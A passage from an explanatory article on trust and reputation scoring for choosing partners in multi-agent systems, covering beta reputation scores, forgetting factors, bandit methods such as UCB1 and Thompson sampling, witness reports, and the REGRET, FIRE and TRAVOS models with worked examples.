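# Trust and reputation scores for choosing partners in multi-agent systems

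## The problem of choosing a partner from its record

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, usually computer programs, that act on their own decisions and deal with one another. An agent often needs something from another agent to finish its work, such as a translation, network bandwidth or a piece of code, and several agents may offer to supply it. Trust and reputation scores are numbers that help the agent choose one of them, and are based mostly on their past performance.

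The choosing agent (called the truster or trustor in older papers) has a task to hand over, and the candidates, or trustees, are the agents that might take it. Candidates differ in quality, and the choosing agent usually cannot check this in advance, so Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, treat every such choice as a risk. The choosing agent may have a record of past work, which might show that one candidate finished nine jobs out of ten and another finished two out of two.

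Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), gave an early formal treatment of the problem. Designers of artificial agents had mostly assumed good behaviour. Marsh objected that this assumption works in a laboratory but fails outside it, where some agents are malicious, and wanted agents to work out for themselves whom to ask for help. Online marketplaces soon made the problem commercially important. *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* (Zacharia and Maes, 2000) starts from the fact that members of electronic communities may never have met and have no information on each other's reputation. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the remedy, which is to let the parties rate each other after a transaction and show the combined ratings to potential future partners.

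Software agents face the same difficulty in what *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) calls open systems. Agents in these systems belong to different owners, join and leave when they like, and may offer the same service at different speeds or levels of quality. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) gives a current example: an agent acting for a tenant will meet agents from vendors it has never dealt with, running models whose origin it cannot inspect.

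### Trust, reputation, competence and honesty

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will return a favour, even though it could gain more by defecting. They say they separate "trust", which an agent learns from its own dealings, from "reputation", which it learns from others, only to make the models easier to study. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, find no consensus on this boundary. They draw it differently, holding that trust implies a decision, so a model that produces only ratings is not a trust model.

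In the simplest usage, a trust score is one agent's estimate of how well a candidate will perform, and a reputation is an estimate that pools several agents' experience. Direct evidence is what the choosing agent has seen in its own dealings, and a witness is a third agent that reports its own experience. Many systems use both direct evidence and witness testimony. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each language-model agent merges its direct evidence with other agents' testimony, using a discounting factor between 0 and 1 to keep the testimony from outweighing the direct evidence.

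A failed job can have two quite different causes. The candidate may be unable to do the work, or able and unwilling. Marsh's illustration of the first is a brother whom one would trust to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane. Ramchurn and colleagues summarise a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone on which competence is only one of the things to believe about a candidate before delegating to it; the others are that it intends to do the task, will stick to that intention and has a motive to help. (Whether an attacker has taken the candidate over is a separate question, and belongs to computer security.)

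A count of successes and failures lumps these causes together. This does little harm while conditions stay the same, because the choosing agent mainly cares whether the job gets done, but it can do a lot of harm when the stakes change. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly by honest sales and partly by rating each other favourably. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying. Even the honest sales were poor evidence of how the men would behave in a sale where cheating was worthwhile.

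### The cycle

Nearly all the mechanisms follow the same loop. The choosing agent gathers evidence about the candidates, turns it into a score for each, chooses one, observes how the task turns out, and updates the record before the next task. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir report a similar scheme by Balke and colleagues, who divide what happens between two transactions into recording, rating, storing, recalling and adapting. The loop has changed little with the arrival of language models. *DART* (2026), a framework for allocating tasks among language-model agents, grades the agent that did a task, updates its failure rate and then its long-term reputation, and writes the result to a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) for the next round of allocation.

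The "observe" step is important, and models usually simplify it. Yu and colleagues list common simplifications, including the assumptions that every outcome is either a success or a failure and that the choosing agent learns the outcome immediately. Neither assumption holds for software with a hidden fault.

The agent's choice of partner also determines what evidence it will have later. A candidate with no record gives agents no reason to choose it, so it gets no chance to build one. This is the cold start problem. Jøsang and Ismail saw it in new merchants, who need time to build a strong rating however good they are. For a complete stranger, Marsh used the choosing agent's general disposition to trust, which reflects all its past dealings, and scaled it by the importance of the task.

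Any starting score has a drawback. Zacharia and Maes hold that a system should not penalise newcomers with low initial scores. But their own SPORAS system starts newcomers low, as Ramchurn and colleagues point out, because otherwise an agent with a bad record could gain by returning under a new name.

### From counts to a beta score

The most obvious score is the raw success rate, but it is misleading when records differ in length. Suppose candidate A has succeeded in 9 of 10 jobs, B in 45 of 50, and C in 2 of 2. Their raw rates are 0.90, 0.90 and 1.00, so C ranks first based on only two jobs, and A and B tie even though B has five times the evidence.

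Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a standard statistical method. Suppose a candidate succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability p, independently each time. Before seeing any outcomes, the choosing agent treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the probability of a particular sequence of s successes and f failures is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new belief about p is proportional to that expression, which makes it a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1.

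The score is the mean of the curve. For whole numbers of outcomes, the area under pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ is s! f! / (s + f + 1)!. To get the mean, one multiplies the expression by p, which raises s by one, takes the area again and divides by the first area. Almost everything cancels, and what remains is

beta score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The score is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, so an agent with no record scores 1/2. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8. They call this the most likely value, but it is the average of the probability curve. The most likely value is the curve's peak, at 7/8.

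| Candidate | Record | Raw rate | Beta score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 10/12 = 0.833 | 0.103 |
| B | 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 46/52 = 0.885 | 0.044 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.194 |

The order is now B, A, C. The last column shows the spread of each curve, and so how unsure the choosing agent should be. B's true rate is probably close to 0.885. C's could be almost anywhere in the upper half, with a one in eight chance of being below 0.5 and about a three in ten chance of being higher than B's. Yu and colleagues pose a similar problem, in which one agent has seen a candidate succeed in 2 out of 2 dealings and another has seen it succeed in 50 out of 100. They cite Wang and Singh's certainty measure, which rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the outcomes conflict.

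The ranking also depends partly on the assumption that all values of p were equally likely at the start. Suppose the choosing agent had good reason to expect most candidates to succeed about nine times in ten, and therefore started with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. A and B would then both score 0.90, and C would rank first again with 11/12, or 0.917. The starting assumption largely determines C's score because C has only two outcomes, whereas it has little effect on a score based on fifty.

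Jøsang and Ismail make the formula more practical with two extensions. First, they let a rater report satisfaction and dissatisfaction as a pair of numbers, so a half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to each count. Second, because candidates change, they reduce the weight of old evidence by multiplying the existing counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, B's fifty outcomes weigh about as much as ten new ones, and A's ten weigh about as much as six and a half. The score reacts faster to a change in behaviour, but B loses much of its advantage in evidence.

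*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies this version to language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly. The model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score. The score starts at 0.5, and forgetting keeps it between 1/12 and 11/12. The code passes on only the score, not the counts. This loses the spread, since 0.75 can come from two successes in two or from eight in ten.

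### From a score to a choice

Three measures show how well a mechanism chooses. Selection accuracy is how often the chosen candidate is the best one available or, on a looser standard, good enough for the task. Regret is the performance lost by not always choosing the best candidate. Over a series of tasks, it is the sum of the gaps between the best candidate's true success rate and the chosen candidate's. Overhead is what the scoring itself adds in trial tasks, messages, computation, storage, delay, model tokens or fees.

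Suppose the true success rates of the three candidates are 0.85 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.95 for C. An agent that follows the beta scores gives the next 100 tasks to B. By the strict standard its selection accuracy is zero, because C was better every time. If 0.90 is good enough for the task, its selection accuracy is perfect. Its regret is 100 × 0.05, or five successes. It might have discovered C's quality with some trial tasks, but those would have added to the overhead, and on the evidence it had, B was the sensible pick. (Only someone who knows the true rates can do this sum, which is one reason researchers mostly test their models in simulation.)

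More accurate scores do not always lead to a better choice of partner. Suppose two candidates have true success rates of 0.90 and 0.88. A harsh mechanism scores them 0.70 and 0.68, so each score is off by 0.20, but an agent using these scores still picks the better candidate. A second mechanism scores them 0.88 and 0.90. Each score is off by only 0.02, but the agent picks the worse candidate, which lowers its expected success rate by 0.02. Which error matters more depends on the agent's options. If it must delegate the task, only the order of the scores matters. If it can also do the task itself and delegates only to candidates that score at least 0.85, the harsh scores lead it to reject two good partners.

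Marsh built this second kind of decision into the formalism. An agent first computes its trust in a candidate for the situation at hand, as the utility of the situation times its importance times the agent's general trust in the candidate. It then computes a threshold, as the perceived risk divided by the sum of perceived competence and general trust, again times importance. It cooperates if the trust exceeds the threshold. With utility 0.8, importance 0.5, general trust 0.6, competence 0.7 and risk 0.5, the trust comes to 0.24 and the threshold to 0.19, so the agent goes ahead. Raise the risk to 0.7 and the threshold becomes 0.27. The agent now refuses, with its trust in the candidate unchanged. (Importance multiplies both sides, so for a candidate the agent already knows, it has no effect on the decision, which is presumably not what Marsh intended.)

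Many models don't specify how to choose a partner once trust has been scored. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir ask which is the better choice, an agent with a trust value of 0.6 and a reliability of 1, or one with a trust value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. Choosing between them requires a further rule about how much uncertainty to accept, or about when to try an untested candidate. In their review of papers from 2002 to 2012, Yu and colleagues found that most work went into evaluating trust and very little into deciding how to use it. The usual rule was to choose the candidate with the highest score, often on the assumption that a candidate can serve any number of requests without getting worse. *DART* does not make that assumption and tracks each agent's workload as well as its reputation.

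All these rules need evidence, and there are five main views on where it should come from. Some researchers hold that the choosing agent's own dealings are enough. Others would have agents ask one another, since witnesses may have seen what the choosing agent has not. A third group wants one shared score for each candidate, which everyone can look up. A fourth group argues that each candidate needs a separate score for each skill, because an agent can be good at one task and bad at the next. A fifth group holds that the choice should not rest on the record alone, because certificates, affiliations and the candidate's motives can also help predict what it will do next.

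## The view that an agent's own experience is enough

When an agent relies only on its own dealings, other agents cannot add ratings to its record. The praise that the eBay painting sellers gave each other would not have influenced a buyer that counted only its own purchases. A candidate can still deceive such an agent by behaving well for a while, but it has to do real work to do so.

The record also fits the agent's own needs. If one agent wants a translation within the hour and another wants it free of errors, the same delivery can be a success for one and a failure for the other. Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths point out in *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation* that a finished trust value from another agent reflects that agent's priorities. Direct evidence also requires no messages and little storage, in the simplest case two counts per candidate.

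Repeated dealings can even improve the candidates. Ramchurn and colleagues describe simulations by Wu and Sun in which sellers bid for contracts. Sellers learned to exploit buyers that always cooperated. The buyers then learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and afterwards copying the other side's last move, and the sellers went back to cooperating because it paid better in the long run. (Ramchurn and colleagues object that the model leaves out the short-run cost of cooperating.)

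### When candidates change

The plain beta score gives a candidate's first job as much weight as its latest. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor, λ, corrects this by shrinking the old counts before each new outcome is added. An outcome from k jobs ago has weight λᵏ, so the record's total weight is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, the total never exceeds the weight of ten new outcomes, however long the two agents have dealt with each other. Older outcomes lose weight gradually, and one from ten jobs ago still has about a third of its original weight.

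Jøsang and Ismail tried the rule on a candidate with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. On the beta scale, the scores are:

| Failures since the change | No forgetting | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.963 | 0.911 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.929 | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.560 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 0.703 | 0.361 | 0.250 |
| 25 | 0.500 | 0.139 | 0.250 |

If a rival has a score of 0.70, an agent without forgetting loses eleven jobs to the failing candidate before it switches, compared with three when λ = 0.9.

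Forgetting also makes an agent overreact to bad luck. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) consider a candidate with five successes followed by one failure. The failure lowers the candidate's score from 0.86 to 0.75 without forgetting, and from 0.75 to just under 0.50 with λ = 0.5.

Whether forgetting helps depends on how the candidate changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled a candidate that moves between four hidden states, in which it succeeds always, 70% of the time, 30% of the time or never, and they varied its chance of staying in the same state from one job to the next. The best λ was close to 1, meaning almost no forgetting, both when that chance was below a half and when the candidate never changed. When the chance was below a half, this was because the long-run average was the best available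 guess about the candidate. Forgetting helped between these extremes, with candidates that hold steady for a while and then switch. One rule of thumb sets λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of jobs over which behaviour is likely to stay the same, but ElSalamouny and colleagues note that its proposers give no way to estimate m. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) also criticises hand-tuned factors and offers an updating method to replace them.

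Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths use a window, which keeps only the latest few dealings. They simulated 50 agents, half of them malicious, and counted the cycles (rounds of work) that an agent needed to adjust to a change in a candidate. When a reliable candidate turned unreliable, this took 58 cycles with a window of 5 dealings and 348 with a window of 30. When an unreliable candidate improved, it took 396 cycles with the shorter window and 831 with the longer one. They do not explain the difference, but it is probably because agents rarely hire a candidate with a bad record and so rarely see it do better. Short windows also gave little protection against a malicious candidate that failed every sixth job. Windows of 5, 10 and 20 did equally badly, and a window of 30 reduced the failures only slightly.

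Jøsang and Ismail's rule discounts old evidence only when a new outcome arrives, so a candidate that the agent has stopped hiring keeps its score indefinitely. Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths instead weight each interaction by its age and let trust return gradually to its initial value when interactions become rare. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that share sensor data, where uncertainty about an agent should grow while no new evidence comes in.

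### Evidence from the right kind of task

Even a recent dealing may be poor evidence if it involved a different type of task. Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths therefore keep a separate record for each type, and compute trust as successes minus failures, divided by their total, on a scale from −1 to 1. They do the same for timeliness, cost and quality. If the agent has never used the candidate for this type of task, it uses the candidate's average across the other types. If it has never dealt with the candidate at all, it uses its own general disposition to trust, as in Marsh's model. For example, a candidate that has completed 9 of 10 translations and 3 of 4 summaries has trust values of 0.8 and 0.5, so it would start at 0.65 on its first code review. This average counts the four summaries as much as the ten translations, and both may be poor evidence of how well the candidate reviews code.

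They also propose a formula for the relevance of witnesses' reports, which doesn't apply to the agent's own record. It adds four terms, for the recency of the witness's dealings, their number, how far the agent trusts the witness's recommendations, and how sure it is of that trust. The recency term is (t − m)/t, where t is the current time and m is the time of the witness's median dealing. As printed, this wrongly gives older dealings a higher score. At time 100, dealings centred on time 90 score 0.1, and dealings centred on time 10 score 0.9. The term for the number of dealings is also larger for witnesses with fewer dealings, so anyone using the formula would need to invert both terms.

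### Why the top score can be the wrong choice

Suppose X succeeds 90% of the time and Y 80%, and an agent always hires the candidate with the higher beta score. It tries X first and X fails, lowering X's score to 1/3. Y still has the starting score of 1/2, so it gets the next job, succeeds and rises to 2/3. Y's score is very unlikely ever to fall to 1/3, so the agent will almost certainly never hire X again. The chance of this sequence is about 8%, and from then on the agent gets, on average, one fewer success in every ten jobs.

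An agent that relies only on its own experience soon discovers when it has overrated a candidate, because it hires that candidate, but it doesn't discover that it has underrated one it never hires. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, constructed a case in which always choosing the candidate with the best average so far makes expected regret grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

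Early lock-in also occurred among language models. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, all now older models, had to assign each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two candidates, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The models received both candidates' records before each choice. Over 30 runs, they mostly settled on one candidate within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even though it was sometimes the worse one. Choosing the worse candidate meant only about five fewer correct answers in 50, but nothing in the models' behaviour suggested that more rounds would have corrected the mistake.

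This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide where to put each coin. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to Thompson, who in 1933 asked which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial. Here the candidates are the machines and the tasks are the coins. Hiring the candidate that has done best so far is called exploitation, and hiring another to learn more about it is called exploration.

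The simplest remedy is to hire a random candidate for a fixed share of tasks, say 5%. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that regret then grows in proportion to the number of tasks, because the agent keeps picking at random long after it has learned what it needs. They had more success with a share that shrinks over time. This method nearly always performed best in their tests when they tuned it well, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they tuned it badly. Their guarantee for it also requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the two best candidates.

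### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The upper-confidence-bound rule needs no such knowledge. The version by Auer and colleagues, UCB1, works as follows:

1. Hire each candidate once.
2. Before each later task, compute x + √(2 ln t / n) for every candidate, where x is its share of successes, n is the number of jobs it has done for the agent, and t is the number of jobs that all candidates together have done.
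3. Hire the candidate with the highest result, record the outcome, and return to step 2.

The square-root term is a bonus for candidates the agent has tried little. It shrinks as a candidate does more jobs and grows slowly while the agent gives jobs to others. Of the three earlier candidates, A has succeeded in 9 of 10 jobs, B in 45 of 50, and C in 2 of 2. After these 62 jobs, the results are 1.81 for A, 1.31 for B and 3.03 for C. They exceed 1, which a success rate cannot, because the bonus is so large. C gets the next job. If it keeps succeeding, it gets the next eleven jobs in total, and then A gets one. With beta scores alone, the agent would have given all these jobs to B.

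The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true rate. With a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), the chance that a candidate's true rate lies above its upper bound is at most 1/t⁴. Apart from such rare errors, the agent hires a worse candidate only while twice that candidate's bonus exceeds Δ, the gap between its true rate and the best one. This stops being the case once n reaches 8 ln t / Δ². Auer and colleagues add a small constant for the rare errors and conclude that, over T tasks, the agent hires each worse candidate at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3 times on average. Each of these jobs costs Δ, so

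expected regret ≤ Σ (8 ln T / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ,

where both sums run over the worse candidates.

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a random number for each candidate from the beta distribution behind that candidate's beta score. It hires the candidate with the highest draw, adds the outcome to that candidate's counts and draws again for the next task. A candidate with a short record has a wide distribution, which occasionally produces a very high draw, so the agent sometimes explores candidates it knows little about. With the records above, B would get the next job about 46% of the time, A 28% and C 25%.

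Thompson sampling rarely tries candidates that are clearly worse. In an example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it picks three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, whereas an agent that explored at random would try the second as often as the third. According to *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits* (2021), Agrawal and Goyal proved that its regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, eventually matches the lowest that any method can achieve. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) applies it to the choice of partners, testing both Thompson sampling and greedy choice for agents that can take only a limited share of the work.

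### What the bounds imply about the number of candidates

The UCB1 bound has a separate term for every worse candidate, so it grows as the list of candidates gets longer. It is also very loose. Suppose T is 10,000 and the true rates are 0.9 and 0.8. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 737 successes, but always hiring the worse candidate would lose only 1,000. With two such worse candidates, the bound is higher than the largest possible loss. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 a lower limit on the regret of any method that does well on every set of candidates, and for this pair their formula gives about 21. In tests by Auer and colleagues, a tuned variant of UCB1 did much better than the original, but they could not prove a bound for it.

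Other bounds do not depend on the gaps. For K candidates and T tasks, *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives UCB1's regret as at most a constant times √(KT ln T). Every method has a worst-case regret of at least √(KT)/20, according to *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021). Going from 10 candidates to 40 doubles this minimum, and the agent needs four times as many tasks to bring the minimum loss per task back to its earlier level. An agent with 1,000 candidates and 200 tasks could not finish the first step of UCB1, which is to try each candidate once, and agents in large populations usually have that little evidence.

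These bounds assume that candidates don't change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated 10,000 tasks with three candidates. The first two had success rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the third had a rate of 0.4 that jumped to 0.9 from task 3,000 to task 5,000. UCB1 responded to the rise quickly because it had seldom hired the third candidate, so the bonus was still large. After the rate dropped back, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the first candidate.

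Garivier and Moulines analysed a version with forgetting, which shrinks every candidate's counts at every task, including those of candidates that the agent did not hire. Neglected candidates therefore regain their bonus and get another trial. Guarding against change in this way can increase regret. With steady candidates, regret can grow as slowly as ln T, which is about 9 for 10,000 tasks, leaving out constants. If candidates may change abruptly, no method can guarantee less than about √T (100), and a method tuned for steady candidates can have regret on the order of T / ln T (about 1,090). *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) builds the same kind of forgetting into both UCB and Thompson sampling for a language-model agent, though to choose its actions and not its partners.

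### Objections and replies

Exploration means giving real work to candidates that will probably do it worse. Defenders answer that the total loss grows more and more slowly, since the main term of the UCB1 bound only doubles when the number of tasks goes from a thousand to a million. The agent can also try candidates on tasks where failure does little harm, although a candidate that behaves well on small jobs may cheat on a large one. The bound assumes that candidates don't adapt to the agent. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also analyse a rigged casino, where the owner sets the payouts to hurt the gambler. The gambler then has to randomise, because an owner who knows a fixed rule can predict every move. If the owner reacts to the gambler, regret becomes hard to interpret, because different choices would have led to different payouts.

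Learning from one's own dealings is also slow. Telling a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 with reasonable confidence takes roughly a hundred jobs with each candidate. But confusing two candidates with such similar success rates does little harm, and a candidate that succeeds only 30% of the time can be identified within a handful of jobs. Many agents also don't need the best candidate. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) considers an agent that accepts any option above a threshold. If at least one option exceeds the threshold, the agent's total regret can stay constant however many tasks there are.

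A more serious difficulty is that an agent may rarely deal with the same partner twice. Ramchurn and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind assume that agents will meet many times. An agent can create repeat dealings by giving all its work to a few partners, and it can carry over what it has learned from other tasks, but neither helps it judge a stranger that it will hire only once. Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths accept this limit in their own model, where an agent asks witnesses whenever its own record is missing, too short or out of date. In their simulations, the agent sometimes did best with its own experience alone and sometimes with witness reports added, depending on the population. They had not yet worked out which conditions favoured each approach.

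## The view that agents should ask one another

An agent that will hire a candidate only once can still learn about it from agents that have hired it before. If the agent hires the candidate often, other agents' records help it judge the candidate sooner. Telling a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 takes about a hundred outcomes, which twenty agents can supply if each has given the candidate five jobs.

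Witness reports can also correct a score that bad luck has lowered. In the earlier example, candidate X failed its first job, which left it with a score of 1/3, behind its rival Y at 2/3. Suppose a witness has seen X succeed nine times and fail once. If the agent adds these outcomes to its own record, X's score rises to 10/13, or about 0.77, and X gets the next job.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) sets out when this simple addition is justified. The result is the same as if the agent had seen every outcome itself, provided that the candidate behaves the same way towards everyone, the witnesses report accurately, and they all mean the same thing by a success. These conditions often fail, and designs differ mainly in how they handle this.

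### Finding witnesses through referrals

Without a central register, an agent has to search for others that have dealt with the candidate. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, adapt a method by Yu and Singh in which agents refer each other to likely witnesses:

1. The agent sends its question to the two acquaintances most likely to know the candidate.
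2. An acquaintance that has dealt with the candidate sends back its ratings.
3. An acquaintance that has not names two others that might know more, and the agent asks them.
4. The search ends when the agent has enough ratings or the chain of referrals is five links long.

With these settings, a search reaches at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 agents. Both limits can be adjusted because the right number of witnesses depends on the resources needed to get each extra report. Huynh and colleagues also consider witnesses at the end of a long chain less reliable.

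*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* gives a rule for discounting testimony along a chain of referrals. It expresses an opinion as shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. The agent multiplies the referrer's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the referrer, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. If the agent's belief in a referrer is 0.8, and the referrer's opinion of a candidate is 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty, the agent ends up with 0.56 belief, 0.08 disbelief and 0.36 uncertainty. Another link of the same strength would raise the uncertainty to 0.49. A longer chain therefore makes the agent more uncertain about the candidate without increasing its disbelief.

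The same method rates the referrers. Once the agent has dealt with the candidate, it gives the referral an accuracy q between 0 and 1. It then adds cq to the referrer's good count and c(1 − q) to its bad count, where c is the certainty of the report. Suppose a candidate succeeds ten times in ten, after one referrer had reported a single failure and another had reported a hundred failures in a hundred jobs. Both were wrong, but the certainty is 0.25 for the single failure and about 0.95 for the hundred, so the more confident referrer loses more. (The printed value for the hundred failures is 0.99, which does not match the paper's own definition of certainty.)

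### Why witnesses may mislead

A witness may have reasons to lie. Teacy and colleagues expect it to overrate its close partners and underrate its competitors. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, add that even honest praise lowers the witness's own standing relative to the agent it praises. To counter these incentives, Jurca and Faltings have brokers buy reports and pay for each one only if the next report on the same agent agrees. Buchegger and Le Boudec object that colluding agents could arrange for the next report to agree.

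An honest witness can mislead too. A candidate may work harder for a customer it values, so that customer's report overstates the service anyone else would get. In the simulations by Huynh and colleagues, the quality of a service falls when the customer is far from the provider, so a nearby witness may accurately report excellent service that a distant agent would not receive.

The agent may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a witness has had ten successful dealings with a candidate and tells two acquaintances, who both report this to the agent. An agent that adds up the two reports counts twenty successes, which raises the beta score from 0.92 to 0.95 and makes the agent more confident, though nobody has seen anything new. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* adds up reports only when their referral paths do not overlap. Buchegger and Le Boudec use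 a simpler safeguard in which agents pass on only what they have seen themselves, which works as long as agents follow the rule.

### REGRET and FIRE

REGRET, which Sabater and Sierra published in 2001, was an early attempt to combine several sources of evidence. It uses a map of the social relations among agents to find witnesses, decide which of them to consult, and weight their reports. It also estimates a candidate's reputation from that of the agents around it, and assigns default scores to roles such as buyer or seller. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir list it among the models that allow for lying witnesses.

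Huynh and colleagues object that REGRET does not specify how an agent would get the map, and most of the model cannot run without it. They also found a fault in how it discounts old ratings. It weights each rating by the time at which the agent recorded it, divided by the sum of all those times. Ratings from times 1 and 2 therefore have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, while ratings from times 100 and 101 have almost equal weights, although both pairs are one time unit apart. The weights also do not depend on the current time.

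Their own model, FIRE, needs no map. It uses the agent's own ratings, witness ratings from the referral search, and rules about roles, such as "expect complete honesty from a team-mate". The fourth source was new, and consists of references that the candidate itself carries. After each job, the candidate asks its customer for a digitally signed rating and keeps the best ones to show to future customers. The signature prevents the candidate from altering a rating but not from hiding a bad one, so references probably make it look better than it is. In return, the choosing agent needs no search, and each customer has to give its rating only once. (The customer also reveals its opinion to the candidate, which may retaliate if the rating is bad.)

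FIRE uses ratings from −1 to 1, and treats each source in the same way. Under its default settings, a rating loses half its weight every five rounds. The trust value T for a source is the weighted average of its ratings. Each source also has a reliability,

ρ = (1 − 0.5ˢ)(1 − D/2),

where S is the sum of the weights and D is the average distance of the ratings from T, using the same weights. The reliability rises with the amount of recent evidence and falls when the ratings disagree. For role rules, which have no age, the designer sets the weights by hand. The overall score is

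Σ WρT / Σ Wρ,

where W is a fixed coefficient for each source. The defaults are 2 for the agent's own experience, 2 for role rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. Here is an example:

| Source | Ratings | T | ρ | W | Wρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 0.2, five rounds old | 0.20 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Witnesses | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, all new | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| References | 1.0 and 1.0, both new | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
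| Role rules | none | – | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The overall score is 0.55. The agent's own experience was much worse, but it consists of one old rating. If the agent had four new ratings of 0.2, the score would fall to 0.40.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers. Ten were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad, and five erratic. Each job earned the customer between −10 and 10 points. Groups of 500 customers used different methods to choose among nearby providers, and tried unknown providers less often as they learned. One group used SPORAS, the shared score by Zacharia and Maes. In a separate run, Huynh and colleagues compared FIRE with a version that had no references. The average points per job were:

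| Method | Job 1 | Job 3 | Job 5 | Job 8 | Job 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 3.52 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 2.30 | 5.06 | 5.52 | 5.53 |
| Own experience and witnesses (separate run) | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| The same with references (separate run) | 0.71 | 2.94 | 5.02 | 5.92 | 5.89 |

FIRE overtook SPORAS at the second job and stayed ahead, though after ten rounds it used an average of only 3.3 ratings per evaluation to SPORAS's 15.6. Huynh and colleagues attribute FIRE's lead to the extra weight it gives to the agent's own experience. SPORAS treats all ratings alike, including those from customers at other distances from the provider. If every customer got the same service, SPORAS's larger pool of ratings would be more useful.

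Customers that used witness reports alone also earned more than customers with only their own experience, at every stage of the simulation. References helped sooner. Customers with only their own experience needed over 100 jobs to do reasonably well, and still did worse than customers with references had done after five. The simulation with references also ran about 15 times faster than the one with witness searches.

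FIRE worked well under changing conditions. In the hardest test, providers and customers joined, left and moved around, and the quality of providers changed, sometimes completely. Customers using FIRE still earned between 4 and 5 points per job, while those using SPORAS did no better than customers choosing at random.

These results depend on honest reporting, however, because FIRE cannot detect lies and every agent in the simulation told the truth. The simulation also made references more informative, because most providers were fairly consistent and even a bad provider's best ratings were usually poor. An erratic provider could look good by showing only its successes, but just five of the 100 providers were erratic.

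### TRAVOS

Teacy and colleagues designed TRAVOS for witnesses that may lie. An agent first calculates the beta score from its own evidence, then its confidence in that score, which is the probability that the candidate's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the score. The agent asks witnesses for reports only if its confidence is below a chosen minimum, because otherwise the risk of being misled and the effort of asking may outweigh the gain.

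Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the minimum confidence is 95%. In the first example, the confidence is 98% for B (45 successes in 50 jobs), 67% for A (9 in 10) and 34% for C (2 in 2). The agent would ask about A and C but not about B.

It then checks each witness against what happened after the witness's earlier reports:

1. Work out the beta score implied by the new report, and find which fifth of the scale it falls in (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on).
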